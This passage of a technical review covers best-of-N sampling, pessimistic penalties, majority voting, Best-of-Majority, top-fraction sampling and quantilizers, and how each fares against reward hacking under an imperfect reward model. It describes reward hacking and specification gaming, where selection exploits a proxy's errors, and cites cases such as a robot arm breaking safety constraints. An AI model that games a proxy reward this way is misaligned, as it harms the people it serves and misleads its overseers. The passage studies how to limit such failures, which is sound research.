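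For example, suppose quality and error are each standard normal and $\lambda = 1$. Best-of-100 then has an average true reward of 1.77, while a perfect reward model would get 2.51. The penalised rule gets at least 2.24. The penalty exactly cancels any positive error, so the rule does at least as well as choosing the best response from the half of the samples with positive errors.

The remaining step is to show that a prediction error can stand in for $\|y_\perp\|$. The theory uses a target network with random weights and a predictor that starts from different random weights and trains only on responses entirely inside $V$. These responses have no $y_\perp$ component, so training never changes the weights that act on it. The predictor learns to match the target inside $V$, but outside $V$ the two networks still differ, by an amount roughly proportional to $\|y_\perp\|$ if they are wide enough.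 Yu and colleagues prove this for linear networks and for networks with one hidden layer where only the first set of weights is trained.

Unlike in the experiments, true reward in the theorem's setting never declines as $N$ grows, so the theorem shows that caution wastes less of the extra samples, but not that it prevents reward hacking. The theory also uses random targets, which performed poorly in practice, although it applies them to vectors that already represent a model's features. The training data differ too. In the experiments, the predictor learned from the language model's ordinary responses, which in the theory have parts outside $V$. If the theory's linear predictor were fully trained on such responses, it would match the target everywhere and the penalty would vanish. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and present the result as a proof of concept.

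### Doubt about the reward, or familiarity of form?

Yu and colleagues interpret the prediction error as uncertainty about the reward. But on GSM8K at $N = 512$, selecting responses by the penalty alone reached 80.3%, 8.8 points above best-of-N. Adding the reward model's score increased that gain to only 9.6 points.

On the two harder sets, using the reward model's score made results worse. At $N = 512$ on BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, the combination 11.0% and the reward alone 1.7%. The order was the same on MATH-500, with smaller differences. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's mistaken associations, which dominate on problems harder than those it was trained on, while the penalty favors responses with familiar patterns.

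That explains why the reward model failed, but not why the penalty should favor correct answers. The predictor was trained only on answers to school mathematics questions, so answers to BigBench-Hard questions should all be somewhat unlike its training data. A measure of doubt would then be high for all of them and give little reason to prefer one. Yet the penalty worked well as a score on its own, so it must reflect something that correct answers share across quite different tasks.

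Format is one possible explanation. The GSM8K prompt required responses to end with four hash signs and the final number, but some didn't. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but not all follow the format, and that the penalty alone at least filters out those that don't. If the grading counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, this filtering raises accuracy without improving the arithmetic. Format errors could also help explain why best-of-N fell as low as 1.7% on BigBench-Hard.

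The case studies can't separate the two explanations, because of the six responses Yu and colleagues print, the three correct ones have the required ending and the three wrong ones don't. One wrong answer without the ending was near the top of 1,000 responses by reward and fell to 996th with the penalty. A correct answer to another question, with the ending, rose from 976th to first.

A simple control would be to discard every response without the required ending and run best-of-N on the rest. If that also reached about 81% on GSM8K, the predictor would only be checking format, with more compute than that needs. The paper has no such baseline. The poor results with random networks don't rule this out, because a reward model's features may represent format better than random ones do. A more direct test would check whether, among responses with the same format, the penalty is larger where the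 reward model's score is further from the true reward.

Familiarity can still be a useful guide when typical answers are mostly right. SLOP's tempering also favours typical responses, though it measures typicality by probability under the reference model. But a penalty for unfamiliar form applies equally to a fabricated proof and to a correct one that uses an unusual method. If C is excellent because it departs from the usual pattern, it may receive the penalty of 0.5, and the rule will then return B.

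## Can agreement among the samples show which responses to trust?

Agreement among the samples can provide evidence about whether to trust a score, without an ensemble or a trained predictor. If 90 of 1,000 solutions to a problem reach one answer and only 10 reach another, a cautious rule can reject the rarer answer however high its score. This requires no extra training, only a way to tell when two responses agree.

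### Majority voting

Majority voting uses no reward model. It samples $N$ responses, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common answer. The method is also called self-consistency, a name from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which drew 40 samples per question. Voting was more accurate on arithmetic than a single response for all four language models tested.

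Voting can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win a large vote. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra samples make the vote less accurate. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this from the law of large numbers. As samples are added, each answer's share of the vote converges to its probability, so the chance that the right answer wins falls to zero. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among thousands of samples will almost never return the right answer, so a single sample is more reliable.

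Weighted voting also uses the reward model, adding up the scores of all responses that reach the same answer. Both rules can be applied to the worked example if A, B, C and D are final answers that many differently worded responses can reach. In a large sample, ordinary voting returns A, the most common answer, whose true reward is 0.2. The weighted totals for A, B, C and D are proportional to 0.10, 0.20, 0.072 and 0.01, so weighted voting returns B, whose true reward is 0.5.

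Neither rule works for a summary or a letter, because two samples almost never match word for word, so each response gets one vote. *ModeX* (Choi, 2026) instead builds a graph of how similar the responses are, splits it into clusters, and returns a response from the centre of the dominant cluster. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) clusters the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and returns the response closest to the middle of the largest cluster.

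### Best-of-Majority

Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, use frequency only to decide which answers the reward model may choose from. Their rule can submit up to $k$ answers, and only the best of them counts. This setting, called Pass@k, suits tasks where one success among several attempts is enough. The rule has three steps:

1. It draws $N$ responses and groups them by final answer.
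2. It drops every answer whose share of the samples is below a cut-off $\alpha$.
3. It submits the $k$ remaining answers with the highest reward, or all of them if fewer than $k$ remain.

Di and colleagues justify the cut-off by pessimism. They argue that a reward model has probably seen few training examples of answers that the reference model rarely gives, so its scores for them are less reliable. That is only a rough guide, since a reward model's training data may come from other language models. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on it. The earlier bound on the reward model's error, $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$, also applies to the policy that always returns one answer $y$, whose coverage coefficient is $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. If $y$ has a probability of at least $\alpha$, the error $\Delta(y)$ therefore satisfies

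$$\Delta(y) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

In the worked example, this limit is 0.45 for a 5% cut-off, compared with 1 for an answer as rare as D. The share of $y$ among the samples estimates $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the rule can use frequency in place of coverage, without the language model's own probabilities.

In the worked example with $k = 1$ and a large sample, a 5% cut-off removes D and keeps C, so true reward tends to 0.8. The rules that depend only on the score could not exceed 0.72. A 10% cut-off also removes C, and true reward tends to 0.5. The 5% cut-off has no effect with 20 samples or fewer, because a response that appears once makes up at least 5% of the sample, so the rule is identical to best-of-N. With 100 samples, the 5% cut-off gives a true reward of about 0.78, compared with 0.29 for best-of-100.

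If D is excellent and C has a true reward of only 0.467, the same 5% cut-off still removes D, and the true reward tends to 0.467, while best-of-N's approaches 1.0.

### The guarantee for Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues assume that there is a single best answer. Its probability under the reference model is then $1/C^*$, where $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient. They set the cut-off slightly lower, at $\alpha = 3/(4C^*)$, because observed shares vary by chance. With enough samples, the rule almost certainly keeps the best answer and drops everything less than a quarter as likely. The regret is then at most

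$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{C^*\varepsilon^2}{k}} + 5\,C^* e^{-N/(32C^*)}.$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, is the reward model's error on the best answer. The second comes from overrated answers that survive the cut-off. It shrinks as $k$ grows because the errors on all $k$ submitted answers have to fit within the same $\varepsilon^2$, so at least one of them must be fairly small. The last term is the chance that the shares mislead the rule, and it becomes no larger than the order of the second once

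$$N \geq 16\,C^*\log\frac{kC^*}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the worked example, this formula asks for about 1,250 samples and a cut-off of 6.75%, although far fewer samples already do well there.

When $C^* \geq 2k$, no rule can improve on this regret by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Di and colleagues prove the main part of this limit using $2k$ answers that have the same probability and score, although one is slightly better than the others. A rule that submits $k$ of them misses the best one in at least half of the possible arrangements.

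Majority voting can fail in this setting even with a perfect reward model. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, and $k$ other answers are each worth 0.5 and twice as common as the best one. In a large sample, the best answer is almost never among the $k$ most common, so regret stays at 0.5 or more. Weighted voting fails in the same way if the mediocre answers are common enough to make up for their lower scores.

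Best-of-N here submits the $k$ highest-scoring answers. If $N$ is below $C^*$, it may not draw the best answer. For larger $N$, in the bad case, the reward model scores $2k$ rare answers just above the best one. Their combined probability is $4k/N$, so about $4k$ of the samples land on them, and they often fill all $k$ places. The regret is then at least of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2/k}$, so the worst case gets worse with more samples. Best-of-Majority is scaling-monotone because its bound only improves as $N$ grows.

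When $k = 1$, the main benefit is this freedom to choose a large $N$. With a single best answer, the average and uniform coverage coefficients are equal, so best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ already has a nearly optimal guarantee. Di and colleagues conjecture that the same isn't true for larger $k$, but the question is open.

The operator still has to choose $\alpha$, and the formula requires the probability of the best answer. The right cut-off is 0.75% if D is excellent, which keeps D, and 6.75% if D is worthless, which removes it. The samples and scores are the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell from them which cut-off to use.

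### Experiments with Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. They drew 2,000 samples per problem for GSM8K and 500 for MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one submitted answer and with ten.

| Cut-off | GSM8K, k = 1 | GSM8K, k = 10 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 10 | AIME24, k = 1 | AIME24, k = 10 |
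|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best-of-N) | 83.6 | 93.3 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.3% | 85.3 | 92.7 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| 0.5% | 85.3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| 1.5% | 86.2 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Majority voting | 82.7 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 36.7 | 60.0 |

With one submission, the cut-off helped on GSM8K and MATH-500. Among 500 samples, the lowest cut-off removes only answers that appear once, yet it raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 points. The best result on AIME24 beat best-of-N by 3.3 points, which is one problem. A high cut-off hurt on these harder problems, where correct answers are probably rarer. It also hurt more with ten submissions than with one, since it can leave fewer than ten answers to submit.

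Di and colleagues also varied $N$ from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24. Best-of-N tended to get worse as $N$ grew, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady. They report that Best-of-Majority beat both alternatives from 200 samples onwards, although the table shows it tied with best-of-N at the 0.5% cut-off they used.

The best-of-N baseline in this comparison ranks answers by the average score of the responses that reach them, whereas ordinary best-of-N returns the answer of the single highest-scoring response. Averaging pulls a common answer's score towards its mean, but an answer that appears only once keeps its full score, even if that score is high by luck. This may favour rare answers and make the baseline weaker than ordinary best-of-N. If so, part of the improvement comes from undoing the effect of the averaging.

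### A vote among winners

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines voting and rewards in another way. The method draws thousands of random subsets of size $m$ from the $N$ samples, with repeats allowed. It finds the highest-scoring response in each subset and returns the answer that wins most often. This approximates the most likely output of best-of-$m$, whereas a single run of best-of-$m$ returns a random one. The subset size $m$ must be much smaller than $N$. At $m = N$, the highest-scoring response overall appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins in all of those, so the vote gives the same answer as best-of-$N$. Setting $m$ to the square root of $N$ worked well.

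With 128 samples, the method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of task, language model and reward model. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B and the GRM reward model, best-of-N solved 64% of problems, majority voting 66%, weighted voting 67% and the vote among winners 70%.

In the worked example, C wins two-thirds of the time when $m = 16$, so the vote returns C and true reward is close to 0.8. But D becomes the most common winner once $m$ reaches 69. With $m = \sqrt{N}$, this happens at about 4,800 samples, and true reward then falls to zero. Voting reduces the effect of luck, which helps when the most common winner is right but removes the chance of a lucky correct choice when it is wrong.

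### Similarity in place of exact agreement

An earlier method extends agreement to open-ended text. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the sample with the highest value of

$$\hat r(y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U(y, y_i),$$

where $U$ measures how similar two responses are, using their embeddings. At $\beta = 0$ this is best-of-N. At very large $\beta$ it is minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation that returns the response most similar to the other samples on average.

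The similarity term also measures distance from the reference model. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other, where the distance between two responses is their dissimilarity. A policy that always returns $y$ can only be turned into the distribution of the samples by moving $1/N$ of its probability to each sample. Its Wasserstein distance from that distribution is therefore the average dissimilarity between $y$ and the samples, which is lowest when average similarity is highest. The KL divergence treats two responses as completely different even if they differ only in a contraction.

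The drawback is the computation needed to compare every pair of samples. There are 8,128 pairs among 128 responses, and ten times as many responses give about a hundred times as many. Jinnai and colleagues cite later work that reduces this growth to linear. The method also needs tuning, because the best $\beta$ varied from 0.05 to 20 across datasets and reward models, although about ten prompts with trusted scores were enough to find a good value.

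A bonus for agreement behaves differently from a cut-off. If $U$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, an answer's average similarity is its share of the samples. In the worked example, the rule then returns D for $\beta$ below 1.28, B for $\beta$ between 1.28 and 3, and A for $\beta$ above 3. It never returns C, because any bonus large enough to rank C above D also ranks B above C. Measuring similarity with embeddings might allow the rule to return C if C resembles B, since similar responses raise each other's totals.

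Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, explain why such a penalty might help. They prove that a version of the rule that can choose among the samples at random maximises reward in the worst case over a set of possible errors in the reward model. For the Wasserstein penalty, this set limits how much the errors on two responses can differ, in proportion to how dissimilar the responses are. The proof doesn't cover the original rule, and they don't check whether real errors fit this description.

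The experiments used 128 responses per prompt and a separate reward model as the judge. The table shows win rates against best-of-N on prompts about harmlessness, with the proxy reward models ordered by how well their rankings match the judge's.

| Rule | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | PairRM | OASST | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with judge | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
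| Random sample | 52.7 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 7.1 |
| Similarity alone | 57.4 | 50.7 | 42.7 | 40.8 | 14.8 |
| Reward plus similarity | 62.2 | 57.1 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 49.9 |
| Reward plus length term | 54.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Similarity helped most when the reward model was nearly useless. With SHP-Large, even a random sample beat best-of-N slightly more than half the time. On two other sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about general instructions, adding similarity made little difference, with win rates between 49.0% and 52.5%.

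The last row shows a much simpler rule, which subtracts $\beta$ divided by the response's length. This rule penalises short responses without comparing samples. It had a higher win rate than the similarity rule in nine of the 15 combinations of prompts and reward model, and a lower one in five. Much of the small gain from regularisation may therefore have little to do with agreement, though the judge is itself a reward model and may score longer text higher.

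### When the common answer is wrong

A language model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. For GPT-4.1 itself, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less, but their majority answer was right about as often. These models date from April 2025, so newer ones may have very different error rates.

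Best-of-Majority can still choose the right answer when the most common one is wrong, because the right answer only has to pass the cut-off and score highest among the answers that remain. In the worked example, it rejects A even though half the samples agree on it. But it does not protect against a common answer that the reward model overrates. If B were worthless but scored 0.9, any cut-off between 1% and 40% would remove D, and the rule would return B. The reward model's mean squared error would then be above 0.33, and the regret bound would be too large to guarantee anything.

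One way to address this problem is to train a model to recognise when the majority is wrong. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model that reads several solutions and writes a final answer. The training problems include some where the most common answer is wrong. The model beat majority voting on all four competition benchmarks tested, and it also beat selection with AceMath reward models.

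Another approach is to collect votes from different language models, as *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) does, in the hope that they make different mistakes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In one comparison, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

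## Is pessimism needed if responses are judged by comparison?

The regret guarantees so far concern average true reward, which people don't report when they only say which of two responses they prefer. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block measure success by win rate instead. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to the best that any selection rule can do by this measure. The paper by Huang and colleagues, which Block co-authored, proved best-of-N suboptimal and introduced InferenceTimePessimism. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the reward model and use different measures of regret.

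### Counting pairs in the wrong order

Because reward models usually learn only from comparisons, Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists at all, beyond the order it puts responses in. They measure a reward model's error by how often it gets that order wrong. For a reward $r$, let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $y$ scores higher than $y'$, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. The *pairwise error* is

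$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y') - \phi_{r^*}(y,y')|\,\big].$$

Without ties, the pairwise error is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. In the worked example, the reward model orders A, B and C correctly but puts D first instead of last. It is wrong whenever exactly one of the two draws is D, so the pairwise error is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0198$.

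Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores. If we double every proxy reward in the example, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.218, but best-of-N makes the same choices and the pairwise error is still 0.0198.

A reward model can also have a small squared error and a large pairwise error. Sriraman and Block construct a case where one response is far better than the rest, which are almost equally good, and the reward model shifts each score up or down by a tiny random amount. The squared error can then be as small as you like, but if the best response has a probability of 10%, the reward model still misorders at least a fifth of all pairs.

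Near-ties like these also affect the worked example. In the version where D is excellent and C is worth 0.467, the squared error is again 0.01, but the pairwise error rises to 0.072, more than three times its earlier value, because the reward model ranks C above B. B is worth 0.5, and few users would notice the difference between it and C. The pairwise error rises even though the response the reward model scores highest is now the best one.

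### The $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence

The other ingredient is a measure of how hard it is to imitate a good policy by sampling from the reference model. Sriraman and Block use the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence in place of the coverage coefficient:

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \max\big\{0,\ \pi^*(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big\}.$$

Suppose we can make each response at most $M$ times as likely as under the reference model. The $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence is the part of the good policy's probability that exceeds this cap. If the good policy always returns C, the cap at $M = 5$ limits C to a probability of 0.45, so the divergence is 0.55. The divergence is 0.1 at $M = 10$ and zero from about $M = 11.1$ upwards.

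This measure is less sensitive to a single extreme ratio than the uniform coverage coefficient is. In the earlier example, where a policy returns a one-in-a-million response once in a thousand times, the uniform coefficient is 1,000, but the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence at $M = 2$ is about 0.001.

### Why best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

Regret is now the good policy's win rate minus the selection rule's, both measured against a single draw from the reference model. Theorem 3 of Sriraman and Block states that for best-of-N it is, up to a constant factor, at most

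$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}} + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

As in the earlier bound on average reward, the first term grows with $N$ because of reward hacking, and the second shrinks with more samples.

The first term arises because best-of-N makes no response more than $N$ times as likely. So when we compare its output with a draw from the reference model, each misordered pair comes up at most $N$ times as often as it would with two draws from the reference model. The proxy win rate and the true win rate therefore differ by at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. For best-of-16 in the worked example, this limit is 0.32, and the actual difference, from the win rates given earlier, is 0.14.

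For the second term, imagine capping the good policy at $M$ times the reference model's probabilities. This loses at most $\mathcal{E}_M$ in win rate. Rejection sampling can imitate the capped policy with $N$ draws, and accepts none of them with a probability of at most about $e^{-N/M}$. Best-of-N has at least as high a proxy win rate as any other way of choosing from the same $N$ samples, including this one. Choosing $M = N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ reduces the chance of failure to $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. (The proof actually gives the first term without its logarithm, so the theorem is slightly looser than it needs to be.)

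Theorem 4 gives the limit for every rule. For any selection rule and any $\varepsilon$ below ½, there is a task with a pairwise error of at most $\varepsilon$ on which the rule's regret is at least a constant times

$$\inf_{M}\big\{M\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}.$$

Best-of-N with about $M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples matches this, apart from a logarithmic factor.

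In the proof, the reward model gives every response the same score. Whatever the rule does, at least half of the reference model's probability lies on responses that the rule makes at most twice as likely as the reference model does. The proof picks a small set of these and makes them the only good responses. If their total probability is 1%, the pairwise error is just under 1%. A policy that makes them 50 times as likely returns a good response half the time, while the rule does so at most 2% of the time, which gives a regret of at least 0.24. The theorem requires that no single response has a positive probability, which is never true of a language model but is a reasonable idealisation for long responses.

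Even a perfect reward model would not remove the need for samples. Sriraman and Block show that if the good policy makes its responses $M$ times as likely as the reference model does, any rule may need on the order of $M$ samples to come close to that policy.

Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking when $N$ is too large. In the worked example, its true win rate peaks at 0.778 with 11 samples and falls to 0.08 with 256. The theorem helps an operator choose $N$ only if the reward model is very accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models agreed with labellers on 71.4% of summary pairs. If the reward model were wrong in every disagreement, $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ would pass 1 at four samples, making the bound uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. Some disagreements come from label noise, so the real pairwise error may be smaller, but it would have to be much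 smaller for the theorem to justify 64 samples.

### Drawing from the top fraction

To stop the decline at large $N$, Sriraman and Block look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - R_{\max}\,\mathcal{E}_M(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each unit of probability above the cap carries a penalty of $R_{\max}$, the highest possible reward, so exceeding the cap never helps. The best policy within the cap gives responses $M$ times their probability under the reference model, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities add up to 1. These responses make up the top $1/M$ of the reference model's distribution.

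In practice, the rule draws $N$ responses, ranks them by proxy reward with ties broken at random, and returns one of the top $\lceil N/M \rceil$, picked uniformly at random. With $M = 10$ and 100 samples, it returns one of the ten highest-scoring responses. It doesn't require solving for a cut-off or using rejection sampling. When $N$ is no larger than $M$, the rule is the same as best-of-N.

However many samples it draws, this rule never makes a response more than $M$ times as likely. On average, $y$ appears $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times among the samples, and each appearance has at most a $1/\lceil N/M\rceil$ chance of being the one returned. Theorem 5 uses this to bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by

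$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac1N.$$

The reward-hacking term now depends on $M$ instead of $N$, and the logarithm is gone. More samples only shrink the last term, so the rule is scaling-monotone.

The table shows the worked example for a very large sample. The last column gives the version where D is excellent and C is worth 0.467.

| M | B | C | D | True reward | True win rate | True reward if D is excellent |
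|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.740 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.785 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.765 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

At $M = 10$, true reward reaches 0.72, the maximum here for any rule that always favours higher scores. The win rate is 0.860, which is 0.095 below that of always returning C. (The first two terms of the bound sum to 0.30.) With only 100 samples, the rule already has a true reward of 0.68, compared with 0.29 for best-of-100.

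But $M = 10$ works so well only because C and D together make up exactly a tenth of the distribution. At $M = 100$ the rule always returns D. The operator must choose $M$ without knowing which version of the example applies, as with $N$, $\beta$ or the cut-off in Best-of-Majority.

As with InferenceTimePessimism, "scaling-monotone" describes the guarantee, and actual performance can dip as samples are added. The proxy win rate of the rule is $1 - \frac{k+1}{2(N+1)}$, where $k = \lceil N/M\rceil$. With $M = 10$, it is 0.909 for 10 samples, 0.875 for 11, and 0.929 for 20. It drops at 11 because the rule then chooses between the top two samples instead of taking the top one. Drawing a multiple of $M$ samples avoids these dips.

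Sriraman and Block extend both guarantees to win rates against a different model, as in benchmarks that compare every response with one from GPT-4. They assume that no response is more than $L$ times as likely under the other model as under the reference model, and the reward-hacking term grows by a factor of $L$. $L$ could be very large for long responses, because small differences in token probabilities multiply. For the top-fraction rule, the last term also shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{M/N}$.

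### Where InferenceTimePessimism does worse

Sriraman and Block show in Proposition 2 that, for any factor $c$, there is a task on which the target distribution of InferenceTimePessimism has at least $c$ times the win-rate regret of the top-fraction rule, even if each uses its own best setting.

A task of the kind they use has three responses.

| Response | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
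|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.39 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

The pairwise error is 0.0198, as in the worked example. With $M = 2.5$, the top-fraction rule draws from the best-scoring 40%, so it returns the overrated response 2.5% of the time and has a regret of 0.02. Best-of-N has its lowest regret, 0.07, with seven samples.

InferenceTimePessimism raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off. The overrated response scores 20 times as high as the good one, and no choice of $\beta$ corrects for this. With a low cut-off, the ordinary response can still be returned, while a higher one favours the overrated response even more. At the best setting, the method returns the overrated response 34% of the time, with a regret of 0.27.

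InferenceTimePessimism does badly in this example because the scores' numerical values are almost meaningless. Their mean squared error is 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee of Huang and colleagues gives no useful limit here. If we replace each score with its percentile among the reference model's responses, InferenceTimePessimism can reach a regret of 0.028, close to the top-fraction rule's 0.02. The proposition therefore shows that a rule that relies on the size of the scores can fail when only their order is reliable. It is weaker evidence against the chi-squared penalty itself.

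In the original worked example, where the scores are mostly accurate, the difference is smaller. The best true win rate is 0.860 for the top-fraction rule, 0.807 for InferenceTimePessimism and 0.778 for best-of-N.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed that AI agents in general draw at random from a top fraction of actions, and called such an agent a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. The proposal is meant for utility functions that leave out something the operators care about. One of its examples is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't account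 for whether it causes a crash.

The safety argument needs only the cap on probabilities. Let $\gamma$ be the trusted distribution and $c(a) \geq 0$ the harm from action $a$ that the utility function leaves out. Drawing from the top $1/M$ makes no action more than $M$ times as likely, so

$$\sum_a \pi_M(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; M\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

If one action in a million is disastrous under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with $M = 10$ takes such an action with probability at most 1 in 100,000 per decision. This holds even if no one knows which actions are disastrous. Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected utility of any strategy with this cap.

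When the trusted distribution is the reference model, this is the same rule that Sriraman and Block derive from the theory of approximate sampling, without citing Taylor. A similar limit applies to best-of-N, with $N$ in place of $M$, so best-of-10 is no riskier by this measure than a quantilizer with $M = 10$. The quantilizer's advantage is that drawing more samples doesn't raise its limit.

*When to use quantilization* points out that penalizing unusual actions and then choosing the action with the highest total score does not give the same protection. An agent that does this tends to settle on one action, and that action may be the one with the hidden harm. SLOP has the same problem when it always picks the response with the highest combined score.

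Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee requires the trusted distribution to have limited hidden harm on average and the hidden part of the reward to have an upper limit. Under those conditions, a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategy. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, large benefits from some actions can offset large harms from others, so the average no longer limits the harm. Only copying the trusted distribution exactly has a guarantee then.

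Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, with human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In all three, agents trained to maximise the proxy reward scored highly on it but did badly at the real task, where the quantilizers outperformed them. Choosing from the top 1% clearly beat imitating the demonstrations at making a simulated one-legged robot hop. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

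One objection is that the cap on probabilities gets weaker with each decision an agent makes. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of five steps with $M = 10$ can make a harmful sequence of actions up to $10^5$ times as likely. A possible reply is to quantilize over complete plans, so that the factor of 10 covers the whole sequence. Carey sets up the multi-step tasks this way, treating an agent's entire policy as one action. This preserves the guarantee but makes selection less efficient, for the same reason that choosing among whole responses needs more samples than choosing among blocks.

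### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate depends on how often a response loses, but not on how bad the loss is. Suppose that D in the worked example is a lethal dose of a medicine, with a true reward of −100 instead of 0. D was already the worst response, so no pair changes order, and the pairwise error and all the win rates stay the same. The top-fraction rule with $M = 10$ still has a win rate of 0.860, compared with 0.5 for a single draw. But it returns D ten times as often as a single draw does, so its average true reward is −9.3 instead of −0.6. The operator should use the rule if the goal is a high win rate, but should return a single draw if the goal is a high average reward.

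Sriraman and Block prove a general version of this. If true rewards have no upper limit, a small pairwise error does not limit regret in average reward, whatever the selection rule. In their construction, the reward model gives a group of responses the same top score, but some of them are worthless. Multiplying the true rewards by a constant leaves every comparison unchanged but can make the regret arbitrarily large.

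In robotics, for example, some failures matter more than others. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the robot study mentioned earlier, includes a task in which a simulated arm had to place a banana. The verifier that scored candidate actions underestimated how strongly the arm would respond. The arm completed the task in every episode, but it broke a safety constraint in four of ten episodes with five candidates and in eight of ten with 50. A judge who compared episodes only by whether the arm finished the task would have seen no difference between the two settings.

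Even if a judge counted every violation as a loss, the win rate would still treat a light touch and a serious injury alike. Filtering out actions that the verifier predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem either. In a test of such a filter with noisy position estimates, the robot chose an unsafe action that the verifier had judged safe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates.

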